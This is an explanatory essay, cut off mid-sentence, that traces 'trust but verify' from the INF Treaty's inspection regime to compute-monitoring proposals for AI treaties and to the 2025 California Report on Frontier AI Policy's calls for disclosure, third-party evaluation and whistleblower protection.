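# "Trust but verify" in AI governance, from arms control to the California report

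## Reagan's proverb and the inspections of the 1987 missile treaty

"Trust, but verify" is the English form of a Russian proverb, *doveryai, no proveryai*, which US President Ronald Reagan made the motto of his nuclear arms talks with the Soviet Union in the 1980s. Writers on AI governance have since applied it to agreements between states and to governments' dealings with AI companies. If two governments agree to limit the AI systems they build, each will want to know whether the other is complying. When a company promises to test its models for dangerous abilities, the government has to decide how far to trust it. The California Report on Frontier AI Policy of June 2025 applies the phrase to companies.

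Verification means using evidence that the checked party does not control to establish whether a declaration is true or a promise has been kept. Under this definition, even an honest safety report by a company about itself is a declaration. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Proposals for AI treaties often start from training compute because it can be counted, much as negotiators counted missiles in the 1980s.

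### The proverb at the White House

Reagan got the phrase "trust but verify" from Suzanne Massie, a historian of Russia who first met him in January 1984, according to *The Reagan Years 1984-88* on Massie's website. In The World's *Suzanne Massie taught President Ronald Reagan this important Russian phrase* (2014), Massie said she taught it to him at a lunch just before he left for the 1986 Reykjavik summit with Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. She told him that Russians like to talk in proverbs and that an actor could learn this one in a minute. Massie may have learned it from Dmitri Shagin, a young Leningrad dissident whom she had asked about proverbs and jokes. The Los Angeles Times' *President Is a Proverb-ial Storyteller With Russians* traced the saying to Shagin, who said he heard Reagan speak "my words" during a later televised summit.

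Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at the Washington summit in December 1987. The transcript in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library, *Remarks on Signing the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (1987), shows that Reagan quoted the Russian maxim "trust but verify" and apologized for his pronunciation. "You repeat that at every meeting," Gorbachev said, to laughter. "I like it," Reagan replied, and he went on to promise "the most stringent verification regime in history". The Los Angeles Times judged that the maxim did much to placate conservatives who had deep reservations about the treaty. In Moscow the following May, Gorbachev offered Reagan another proverb, that it is better to see once than to hear a hundred times, which describes the treaty's method better than Reagan's maxim does.

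### What "verify" meant in practice

The treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It came into force on 1 June 1988 and gave the two countries three years to destroy them. It was the first US treaty to let each country's inspectors onto the other's soil, as the Carnegie Endowment (2007) noted.

Verification began with an exchange of data. Under the treaty (Ronald Reagan Presidential Library, 1987), each side listed every missile, launcher and piece of support equipment it held on 1 November 1987, and the bases and depots where it kept them. Each side then had to update the list every six months, give thirty days' warning before destroying anything, and report each movement of a missile within 48 hours of its completion. A missile could be only at a listed place or in transit between listed places for at most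 25 days. If an inspector or a satellite found one anywhere else, that was a violation, whatever the missile was for.

The baseline inspections, which ran for sixty days from 1 July 1988, were meant to check the lists against what was at the sites. An official history on the Federation of American Scientists' site counts 114 American inspections covering 129 Soviet sites, and 31 inspections by Soviet teams. Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty* records that the results generally confirmed the declared figures. The teams also measured and weighed the missiles, and those measurements became the standard for every later inspection.

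Each country destroyed its weapons at a few designated sites while the other side watched. Immediately beforehand, an inspector confirmed the type and number of items. Crews then burned or blew up the stages of ballistic missiles and sawed cruise missiles in half lengthwise. An inspector had to keep a burning stage in view until the fire was out, and afterwards a representative of each side signed to confirm the result. The Soviet Union also launched 72 of its SS-20s unarmed to eliminate them. These three-warhead missiles had worried Western Europe most. By the end of May 1991, the Soviet Union had eliminated 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, according to the State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001).

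While this went on, and for ten years after, each side could also turn up at short notice. The treaty set a yearly quota:

| Period after entry into force | Short-notice inspections allowed to each side per year |
|---|---|
| First three years | 20 |
| Next five years | 15 |
| Last five years | 10 |

That makes 185 visits over thirteen years. Richter describes the procedure. A team of up to ten gave 16 hours' notice of its arrival at an agreed airport and named the site only after landing. The host then had one hour to stop missiles, launchers and support equipment from leaving the site, and nine hours to get the inspectors there. The inspectors had 24 hours to look into any building, vehicle or container large enough to hold a banned item. They could not take photographs themselves, so their escorts took them on request, using instant film that produced two prints, one for each side.

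To monitor new production, up to thirty Americans lived beside the Soviet plant at Votkinsk and watched its gate around the clock. The plant needed watching because it had assembled the SS-20 and was still assembling the SS-25, a permitted intercontinental missile whose second stage differed in length from the SS-20's by a few centimetres. The Americans could never enter the plant, but any vehicle big enough to carry an SS-20 had to leave through the main portal, where they could measure and weigh it and X-ray its load. Eight times a year they could also have a missile canister opened. The United States had no comparable plant in operation, so the Soviet team watched a former one at Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the Pershing II.

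A serious dispute also arose at the Votkinsk gate. In March 1989 Soviet officials refused to let three railcars carrying missile stages pass through the American X-ray scanner, saying the two sides had not yet agreed that it was ready for use. The US secretary of state complained to the Soviet foreign minister, both governments sent experts to the plant, and after five days of meetings they agreed on a procedure. Richter reports no further trouble there. It helped that the two sides had a way to settle a dispute about magnetic tape and X-ray safety before it became an accusation of cheating.

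Between visits, each side watched the other mainly by satellite. Diplomats call satellites and a state's other tools for watching another state from outside "national technical means". The treaty forbade each side to interfere with the other's satellites or to hide missiles from them. For up to three years, either side could also ask the other, six times a year, to open the shed roofs at a base for longer-range mobile missiles and park the missiles in the open. The host had six hours to comply.

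### Four questions for any regime

Take away the missiles and the treaty leaves four questions that apply equally well to a factory, a data centre or an AI company:

1. What does the checked party have to declare?
2. Who has the right to look, and where?
3. Who does the looking?
4. What follows a breach?

The INF Treaty's declarations listed missiles and launchers but not nuclear warheads, which was a large gap. Each side could remove the warhead before a missile reached the destruction site, and did not have to dismantle the warhead.

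The treaty allowed only the two governments to inspect, and only at declared sites. Its text, in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library, grants no right to inspect an undeclared site on suspicion and bars inspectors from working missile factories and the launch sites for research rockets. These terms are narrower than the slogan "anytime, anywhere", which Richter uses for the short-notice visits.

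Each country's inspectors worked for its own government and inspected the rival's sites. Reagan ordered the creation of an On-Site Inspection Agency in January 1988, with a budget of $120 million a year and up to 200 experts and linguists. The Soviet inspectors answered to the defence ministry. The American agency's own history opens with the proverb. The great merit of the arrangement is that an adversary can be relied on to look hard, but it also means that every finding comes from an interested party. The treaty dealt with this by confining inspectors to facts. Their reports gave what they had counted and measured, with the host's comments attached, and only the governments could say whether it amounted to a violation.

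If either side suspected a breach, it could convene a joint body, the Special Verification Commission, to "resolve questions relating to compliance". The commission had no judge and could impose no penalty. The only other recourse was to withdraw, which a party could do on six months' notice if it thought its supreme interests were in jeopardy.

### How the treaty ended

The inspections ended on 31 May 2001, as the treaty provided. By then, according to the State Department, American teams had carried out 851 inspections and Soviet or successor-state teams 540. The ban had no end date, so each side then had to check compliance with its own satellites and intelligence.

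The State Department found in every annual compliance report from 2014 to 2018 that Russia was violating the treaty with a ground-launched cruise missile of prohibited range, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. Russia Matters identifies the missile as the one American officials called the SSC-8, and reports that Russia denied the violation and made allegations of its own against the United States. Richter points out that the two governments no longer had jointly gathered data to settle such a dispute, and that they failed to revive the inspections. The United States gave notice of withdrawal on 2 February 2019 (Atomic Archive, *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*) and left six months later, followed by Russia.

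The inspections might not have caught this missile even if they had continued. Short-notice visits were limited to declared sites, and gate monitoring covered factories for ballistic missiles, not cruise missiles. American officials believed they had found the violation anyway, and said so publicly for five consecutive years, but they had no way to penalize Russia for it. The only remedy in the text was withdrawal, which released Russia from the ban as well as the United States. Other pressures were weakening the treaty by then, including the growing arsenals of states that had never joined, so the episode does not isolate the effect of weak enforcement. Still, a state determined to cheat has little to fear from a treaty whose only remedy for a detected breach is withdrawal.

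### Does whoever verifies trust?

An old complaint against Reagan's motto is that it contradicts itself, because people who trust each other don't need to check. In *Trusting relationships in international politics*, Keating and Ruzicka suggest that we can find out whether states trust each other by looking at whether they hedge. By that test, stationing thirty foreigners with an X-ray machine at a factory gate is clearly a hedge. Some politicians have openly disclaimed trust. In 2015 Secretary of State John Kerry defended the nuclear agreement with Iran by insisting that not one sentence of it depended on trust.

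*Trust or verification?* (Wheeler, Baker and Considine, 2016) quotes Kerry as an example of the view that verification substitutes for trust, and rejects that view as an account of the INF Treaty. It treats trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable in the expectation that the other side will not take advantage. Letting in inspectors makes a state vulnerable because they see its bases and learn its habits. It also makes the leader who agreed to it vulnerable. The paper therefore argues that a government must trust its adversary to some degree before it will accept intrusive inspections.

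Their evidence is mostly about Gorbachev. In 1986 he told his negotiator at a Stockholm conference on military confidence-building to accept on-site inspections, although the General Staff, the defence ministry and the KGB opposed them. The chief of the General Staff accused the negotiator of "state treason". According to an adviser, Gorbachev never again spoke of Reagan in private as he had before Reykjavik. In June 1987 he accepted inspections of the intermediate-range missile sites as well. Greiner, in *The INF Treaty in Perspective*, agrees that the missiles would have stayed in Europe if the two men had not trusted each other.

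The rival explanation is that Gorbachev had no choice because the Soviet economy was failing. Wheeler and colleagues agree that economic weakness helped him win support at home, but argue that his closest competitors for the leadership in 1985 would probably have chosen confrontation under the same pressures. That is plausible, but it is clearer evidence that Gorbachev mattered than that his trust did. The evidence of his trust is also mixed. In his memoirs, he called an April 1987 meeting with Secretary of State George Shultz a milestone, but at the time he complained to the Politburo that Shultz had brought nothing new, and he accused the Americans of extortion. The chapter's more modest claim is more convincing. Some trust between the leaders was needed to get the inspectors in, but it was never enough to make them unnecessary, because each leader needed the support of colleagues who still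 deeply distrusted the other side.

Whether inspection builds more trust depends on what the inspecting side is willing to believe. Allan Krass, whom Wheeler and colleagues quote, wrote in 1985 about American officials who saw even Soviet compliance as a disguise. He argued that under such assumptions, verification could lead only to demands for more verification. In the baseline inspections of 1988, by contrast, the counts matched the lists, and each side came to think better of the other's intentions.

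Trust and verification can also apply to different things, which resolves the contradiction more simply. The American inspectors at Votkinsk checked what came out of the gate, but they relied on trust, or on satellites, for assurance that nobody was assembling SS-20s at a plant missing from the list. Every regime leaves some things unchecked and relies on trust for those, whether or not anyone has chosen to extend it.

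## Proposals to verify AI treaties by monitoring computing power

The American inspectors at Votkinsk could weigh and measure a physical object. An AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and nobody can tell from outside a data centre what kind of model the machines inside are training. Some advocates of AI agreements between rival states have nevertheless adopted Reagan's approach, and even his words. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* quotes "Trust, but verify" and argues that the two countries need tools to check each other's AI development. Most such proposals rely on compute monitoring, which means tracking AI chips and what their owners use them for, to check whether rules on AI development are being followed.

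### Why chips

Developers train frontier models on thousands of specialized processors working together for weeks or months. Running that many chips takes a lot of power and cooling, and very few companies can make them. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they use, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a few factories could therefore count nearly every new AI chip.

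The other ingredients of AI are harder to count than chips. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) considered tracking electric power or algorithms but preferred chips because the alternatives have broader uses. The finished model is harder still to track, since anyone who holds the weights can copy them without leaving a trace.

### What carries over from nuclear arms control

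Nuclear inspectors have already dealt with some of these problems. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews three kinds of agreement: non-proliferation treaties, American-Soviet arms limits and test bans. For each kind, the strongest widely used verification system had no known major failure to detect violations, though weaker systems did worse. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons, at first concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. After Iraq nearly built a bomb while under inspection, governments gave the agency stronger powers.

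Baker argues that the main obstacles to checking AI chips are ones that states have overcome before. Governments may not want to disclose where their data centres are, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear missile bases were. Baker roughly estimates that inspections would cost at most a little more than states already accept for nuclear non-proliferation. AI inspections lack a precedent, but the strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones. The superpowers, for example, accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. Baker therefore recommends starting with a limited system whose powers governments can extend quickly.

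These conclusions depend on preparations that were still incomplete in 2023, most importantly a secure way to inspect chips without exposing what is on them. Baker also expected states to accept less expense and inconvenience for AI than for nuclear weapons, because they gave AI security a lower priority.

AI differs from missiles in other ways. A cruise missile sawn in half is destroyed, but a developer who deletes a forbidden model may have kept a copy. The INF Treaty could ban a whole class of weapon, whereas no government would agree to ban AI chips, which have many lawful uses. Nuclear non-proliferation is a closer precedent here, because the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. Secrecy is also a harder problem for AI, because an inspector who could read a chip's memory might copy the model itself, while one who measured a missile learned only its dimensions.

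### How to catch a Chinchilla

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) presents a scheme meant to get around the secrecy problem. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.) Shavit assumes that chip owners, whether companies or governments, will break the rules only if they can still appear to follow them.

The scheme starts with a register of chips. Inspectors count the chips at the factory, follow them through packaging and shipping, and record each chip's serial number under its owner's name. Owners must report every resale or loss. If a batch disappears in transit, the last holder is held responsible.

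Each chip also logs its activity. At random moments, on average once every ten days in Shavit's example, software built into the chip pauses the work and takes a snapshot of the part of the model then in memory. The owner stores the snapshot. The inspector gets only a hash of it, a short string of characters that does not reveal the contents but will no longer match the snapshot if anyone changes it. The moments have to be random because an owner who knew the schedule could load a harmless model just before each snapshot.

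The developer keeps a record of every training run, including the data in the order it was used, the settings, and intermediate versions of the model, called checkpoints. The developer also gives the inspectors hashes of this record, so it cannot secretly rewrite the record later.

Inspectors then draw chips at random from the register and examine them at the data centre or at a neutral site. They confirm the serial numbers, read the logs and look for signs of tampering. For every snapshot they find, the developer must produce the record of the run it came from.

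A developer could invent a record, so the inspectors repeat parts of the training. Repeating all of it would take as much computing power as the original run. The inspectors take a checkpoint, train it for *k* steps on the recorded data, and compare the result, *W′*, with the next recorded checkpoint, *W*. The record passes if the distance between them, ‖*W* − *W′*‖, is below a small tolerance. The inspectors allow this tolerance because tiny hardware errors make even two identical runs diverge.

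All this happens on a small "trusted cluster", a group of computers that both sides have vetted and that has no connection to the outside world. The inspectors learn whether the record passed, but they don't see the data. They can also use the cluster to check whether the run broke a rule, such as a limit on training compute or on the model's score in a test of dangerous abilities.

Partial re-running is the least secure step. Shavit took it from earlier work on proving who had trained a model, and other researchers had already defeated the original version with forged records. He leaves a reliable version as an open problem. The logging software also cannot yet distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt.

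### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors do not need to examine every chip, because one incriminating snapshot is enough. Suppose that a share *f* of the registered chips took part in a forbidden run and that inspectors pick *n* chips at random. Each pick misses with probability 1 − *f*, so the chance of at least one hit is:

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

With 300 inspections, the chance of detection is about 95% if 1% of the chips took part, but only about 26% if 0.1% did. To reach 95% in the second case, inspectors would have to inspect about 3,000 chips. In general, 95% confidence takes about 3/*f* inspections, where *f* is the fraction of chips that took part.

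Random inspections look promising for detecting the largest training runs. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world. A run on 100,000 chips would use about 0.5% of them, and about 600 random chip inspections would have a 95% chance of finding at least one chip in the run.

Shavit's formula also allows for chips that took part but hold no snapshot. If chips take a snapshot every ten days on average, about 5% will have none after a month, which lowers the 95% in the first example only to 94%. He estimated that about 232 inspectors, each examining 1,000 chips a year, could police runs of 10²⁵ operations worldwide. The IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021. He assumed a world stock of 10 million chips, and doubling that stock would require about twice as many inspectors.

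The formula's assumptions are harder to guarantee than the sample size. The owner must be unable to predict or influence which chips the inspectors choose. Each chip's log must be accurate or show signs of tampering, and the re-running test must be able to expose a forged record. Snapshots from early in a run do not help, because the developer might have stopped before reaching the limit, so Shavit promises only to catch runs of at least twice the limit.

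Above all, the register must be complete, because inspectors can only draw chips that are on it. If a forbidden run takes place entirely on unregistered chips, *f* is zero and inspectors have no chance of a hit, however many chips they examine.

### What exists and what needs years of work

By 2025, researchers had added many other methods to Shavit's. Baker and colleagues sorted more than twenty mechanisms into six "layers", each of which could in principle verify compliance on its own if fully developed:

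| Layer | How it works | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through a protected channel | Ready to set up |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Simple, with precedents |
| National intelligence | States use spies, hacking and intercepted signals | Already in use for other purposes |
| Security features in chips | Chips log traces of their own activity | Some features are common, but using them for verification raises unsolved problems |
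| Network taps | Devices compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | Need development, and the strongest versions need new hardware |
| Sensors | Power meters and similar devices show whether the declared work accounts for all the computing | Need development, manufacture and trusted clusters |

The methods available now depend on people, and nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state. A whistleblower programme may fail if only a few loyal employees know about the violation. The technical methods could provide more precise evidence, but Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around them until engineers make substantial progress.

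The parties to a treaty might not trust each other's hardware. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record everything that enters and leaves a group of AI chips without needing a processor that both sides trust. Inspectors would still have to analyse the recording, and the method does not cover undeclared chips.

Other work from 2025 covers similar ground. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, examines several possible agreements under pessimistic technical and political assumptions, to make its conclusions robust. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart's survey, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, lists up to a hundred measures. Koopmanschap and Barten compared these two works with six others, including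 the one by Baker and colleagues. Seven of the eight include on-site inspectors, the oldest verification method, and seven include a register of chip locations, but only three include re-running declared work.

### Where the proposals disagree

Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, four would prohibit training runs above a set amount of compute. The limits span a factor of a thousand, from 10²⁴ operations in a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues to 10²⁵ in another proposal and 10²⁷ in the other two.

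The choice largely determines what kind of inspection is possible. By Shavit's figures, about thirty of Nvidia's H100 chips could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in a year. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of those chips among 20 million, inspectors would have to examine nearly two million. The draft treaty would instead move chips into monitored facilities, where inspectors would at first have continuous access. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this technically sufficient, because inspectors could have a chip switched off if they could not establish what it was doing. This arrangement would also be far more intrusive than anything in the INF Treaty. Baker and colleagues cover only activities that use thousands of chips for months, partly to keep inspectors away from small clusters and home computers.

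Governments would have to keep lowering even a high limit, though, because as algorithms improve, developers can reach the same capabilities with less computing power. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) therefore asks how governments could check limits on the research itself. Inspectors would then have to judge what scientists were working on, which is much harder than measuring computing power.

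Researchers also disagree about how well investigators could find hidden chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, but that about a million would remain unaccounted for. Smaller data centres are much harder to find than very large ones. They conclude that the search for hidden chips will fail before other parts of the system do, leaving a regime that "monitors only the compute that actors choose to show". Baker and colleagues are more optimistic because employees and intelligence agencies may reveal a secret site. The nuclear record gives both sides some support. The IAEA missed secret facilities when it looked mainly at declared ones, and did better once it had tips from intelligence agencies and stronger powers to follow them up.

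Some researchers doubt that computing power is the right thing to measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear inspectors take physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, but that no comparable method can reveal a harmful AI outcome in advance. Baker and colleagues concede much of this. Even if inspectors proved that a developer stayed under a computing limit, the model could still be dangerous.

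Researchers have written less about how to respond to a breach. Koopmanschap and Barten stop at detection, and Baker and colleagues mostly do too. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) includes the response in a mathematical model of two rivals that agree to pause frontier AI. In this model, cooperation can last as long as neither country loses more from the monitoring needed to deter cheating than it gains from the agreement. But if the supply of computing power keeps growing during the pause, a country that cheats can reach the paused frontier sooner, which leaves the other less time to react. Six months' notice of withdrawal, which the INF Treaty required, could then be useless.

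### What governments had agreed by late 2026

None of the main initiatives of late 2026 would create a system like those above. The closest is the Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress intended to stop the smuggling of advanced American chips to China. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), exporters could meet its requirements through inspections, company attestations or signals that show where a chip is.

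*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a way to check a chip's location, in which a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within one millisecond means that the chip is at most 150 kilometres from the server. The paper presents such checks as a way to test methods for later AI treaties. They would help keep a register of chips accurate, but they show only where a chip is, not what it is doing.

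It is disputed whether companies can do this on a large scale. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said that Nvidia representatives had told him privately, though never in writing, that they could do it. Congress was considering adding the bill to its annual defence legislation in December. On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, signalled support for a set of bills to restrict chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

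The Chip Security Act would allow inspections without requiring them. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March, which lists "periodic on-site audits or inventories" as one of several options for the Commerce Department to choose among. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that "periodic" visits need not be random or at short notice, so an owner could prepare for them. The objection is fair, because Soviet and American inspectors named the site they would inspect only after they had landed. The bill also covers only chips in foreign countries, so a foreign buyer might have to admit auditors while American data centres would not.

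The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 is a voluntary international declaration. Under the text in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), signatories commit to common evaluation methods and to sharing information about serious incidents. Developers promise to support outside evaluation of their models "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and to build in ways of shutting them down. The declaration does not mention chips or oblige any state or company to admit inspectors. The Dutch government lists nine countries and nine companies as signatories, including Britain, France, OpenAI and Anthropic, while Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* reported six countries and ten companies. Neither list includes the United States or China. The French group CeSIA said the call lacked teeth, as Stanciuc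 (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*.

Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He suggested that they begin with safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reported. The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common methods to "evaluate and verify risks", in the words of Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He did not call for a duty to admit inspectors, and governments have yet to draft a framework that could include one.

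## The California report of June 2025

No government has yet signed an AI treaty that inspectors could verify, but AI companies have made governments many promises. In July 2023 seven of them, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed at the White House to test their systems before release, protect their model weights from theft, and report publicly on what the systems could and could not do. Nine more companies had joined by July 2024. Under the fact sheet in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), independent experts would do part of the testing, but no outside body was required to check that this happened. O'Brien and Miller (2023) pointed out in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* that the companies had not said who would audit them or hold them accountable.

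*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) later scored 16 companies on the eight commitments, using 30 yes-or-no questions and what each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, which means only that the researchers found no public evidence of it. Just one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, and companies have good reasons to keep quiet about their security. But the researchers relied entirely on the companies' own publications, so even OpenAI's 83% is based on what the company says about itself.

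At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, 16 organisations each promised to publish a safety framework and define the level of risk they considered intolerable. They would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep it below that level. Each company set its own threshold. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) asks companies to explain "how, if at all," outsiders help to assess their risks and their compliance. Four developers had already agreed at the Bletchley summit of 2023 to let outsiders test their models before release. By late April 2024 three of them had not given the British government's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

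California's legislature then tried to put obligations into law with SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm, and set up a state Board of Frontier Models to oversee them. Developers would also have had to be able to switch off the models they controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill selected models by their cost and computing power, which he wrote could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, but he wanted rules based on "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI.

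Newsom asked three people to lead that work: Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Jennifer Tour Chayes, the dean of computing at UC Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment and a former justice of California's Supreme Court. Their working group published a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 comments, and issued the final version on 17 June. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) set out principles for legislators to use in writing a bill, but did not endorse any bill.

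### Lessons from other industries

The working group describes its principles as "rooted in an ethos of 'trust but verify'". The phrase comes from arms control, but the group's three main case studies are about tobacco, energy and the internet.

By the 1950s independent researchers had linked smoking to lung cancer, and a 1954 study by the American Cancer Society found a death rate 52% higher among smokers. The tobacco companies' own research confirmed the harm, but they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. One executive declared that "doubt is our product". The first regulation, in 1966, required only a one-line warning on cigarette packs that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The companies had lobbied for this warning and against stronger ones, including a skull and crossbones proposed in South Dakota. Lawsuits eventually forced the companies to make their internal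 papers public. In 1998 the four largest companies settled with 52 state and territory attorneys general, at an estimated cost of $200–240 billion over the first 25 years.

The energy companies also knew more than they admitted. In 1968 a report for the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade body, predicted that carbon dioxide levels could rise 25% by 2000 and warned of melting ice caps and rising seas. ExxonMobil's researchers later modelled global warming with 63–83% accuracy, according to Bommasani and colleagues, while the company called such projections speculative. A Stanford engineer told the institute's secret task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt". Six months later, in 1980, the institute published an optimistic booklet about the future of fossil fuels.

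Tobacco and oil companies misled the public about evidence they held, but outside checks might not have prevented the damage. Independent doctors had already published the case against cigarettes, and academic climate projections agreed with ExxonMobil's, yet governments still acted late. The argument for checks is stronger for AI. Researchers could study smokers without a cigarette company's permission, but nobody outside a developer can test an unreleased model unless the developer allows it.

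The internet case has no comparable wrongdoer. A 1976 article counted 339 computer crimes from 1974, with an average loss of $544,000, and warned that most operating systems were too disorganized to secure. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program to count the machines on the internet. It spread out of his control and compromised 5–10% of them within a day. A court convicted Morris, but the weaknesses remained as the internet became a commercial network. Bommasani and colleagues put consumers' losses at 0.9–4.1% of GDP a year, which is hard to reconcile with their statement in the same passage that the missed opportunity costs the country "millions of dollars annually". Their lesson, which does not depend on the figure, is that engineers can build in safety most easily at the start, so governments have limited time to ask for it.

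### The evidence dilemma

A government that acts early has to rely on limited evidence. The working group draws its description of this "evidence dilemma" from an international scientific assessment by 96 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Early safeguards may prove ineffective or unnecessary. But if a government waits, a sudden jump in AI capabilities could leave it unprepared or make the harm impossible to prevent. Some risks do not pose this dilemma because there is already evidence of harm. Criminals are using AI to run scams and to make sexual images of people without their consent. Experts disagree about dangers that are harder to observe in advance, such as AI-assisted biological attacks and loss of human control.

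Bommasani and colleagues respond with rules whose main purpose is to produce evidence. Requiring a company to disclose its test results gives earlier warning if the danger proves large, and is a relatively small burden if it doesn't. This eases the dilemma, but somebody must still decide when the evidence justifies restricting a model.

Between the draft and final versions of the report, the group found growing signs that AI could help novices with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic put extra safeguards on its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Much of this evidence came from the companies' own safety documents, so the need for outside evidence was plain even as the group worked.

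### What the working group would trust, and what it would check

The group trusts developers' expertise because they know the most about what their models can do. But it does not want the public to rely on claims that only the developer can check, and it proposes four other sources of evidence.

**Public disclosure.** Developers would publish how they acquired their training data, which risks they found, how they reduced them, how they protect model weights and what tests they ran before release. For tests done by outsiders, they would also disclose how much time and access the testers had, who paid them, and whether they were free to speak. The group generally prefers publication to private reports because journalists, academics and citizens are often the first to notice harm. A published disclosure is still the developer's own declaration, but it gives other people specific claims to test.

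**Third-party evaluation.** Developers often hire contractors to test their models. The working group also wants evaluators with no commercial ties to the developer, partly because thousands of people are willing to do the work, far more than any company could employ. Companies' terms of service often forbid safety research, which discourages these evaluators because they may lose access or be sued if they expose a flaw. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a "safe harbor" to protect good-faith testing from such retaliation. Similar rules already protect people who look for security flaws in software.

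Like the INF Treaty's ban on interfering with satellites, a safe harbor protects outside observers without giving them inside access. Researchers could examine any model a company had released, but would have no right to see one it was still training.

**Whistleblower protection.** Employees have access to information about their company that outside researchers lack. Existing protections mostly cover reports of law-breaking, but a company that releases a model in violation of its own safety policy may not be breaking any law. Bommasani and colleagues therefore suggest that legislators consider protecting good-faith reports of other risks, and perhaps extending protection to contractors. They deliberately leave aside non-disclosure agreements, although a contract that forbids an employee to speak is an obvious obstacle to reporting.

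**Adverse event reporting.** Once a model was in use, developers would have to report certain harms to the government. Users could report them voluntarily, which matters because a developer might prefer not to find its own failures. Regulators already run such systems for aircraft incidents and vaccine side effects. The group would start with a narrow list of harms, so that trivial reports do not bury serious ones, and pass the reports to agencies that already have authority over the relevant field. It concedes that many people fail to report even when the law requires it.

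### The scores behind the case for disclosure

The group used the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index to show how little developers disclosed. Rishi Bommasani, the group's lead writer, had helped create the index, which awards points for 100 kinds of information that a developer might publish. Developers averaged 47% for information about risks, 34% for training data, 31% for measures to reduce risks, and 15% for the effects of their models in use.

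Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, found that the overall average then fell most of the way back to its 2023 level:

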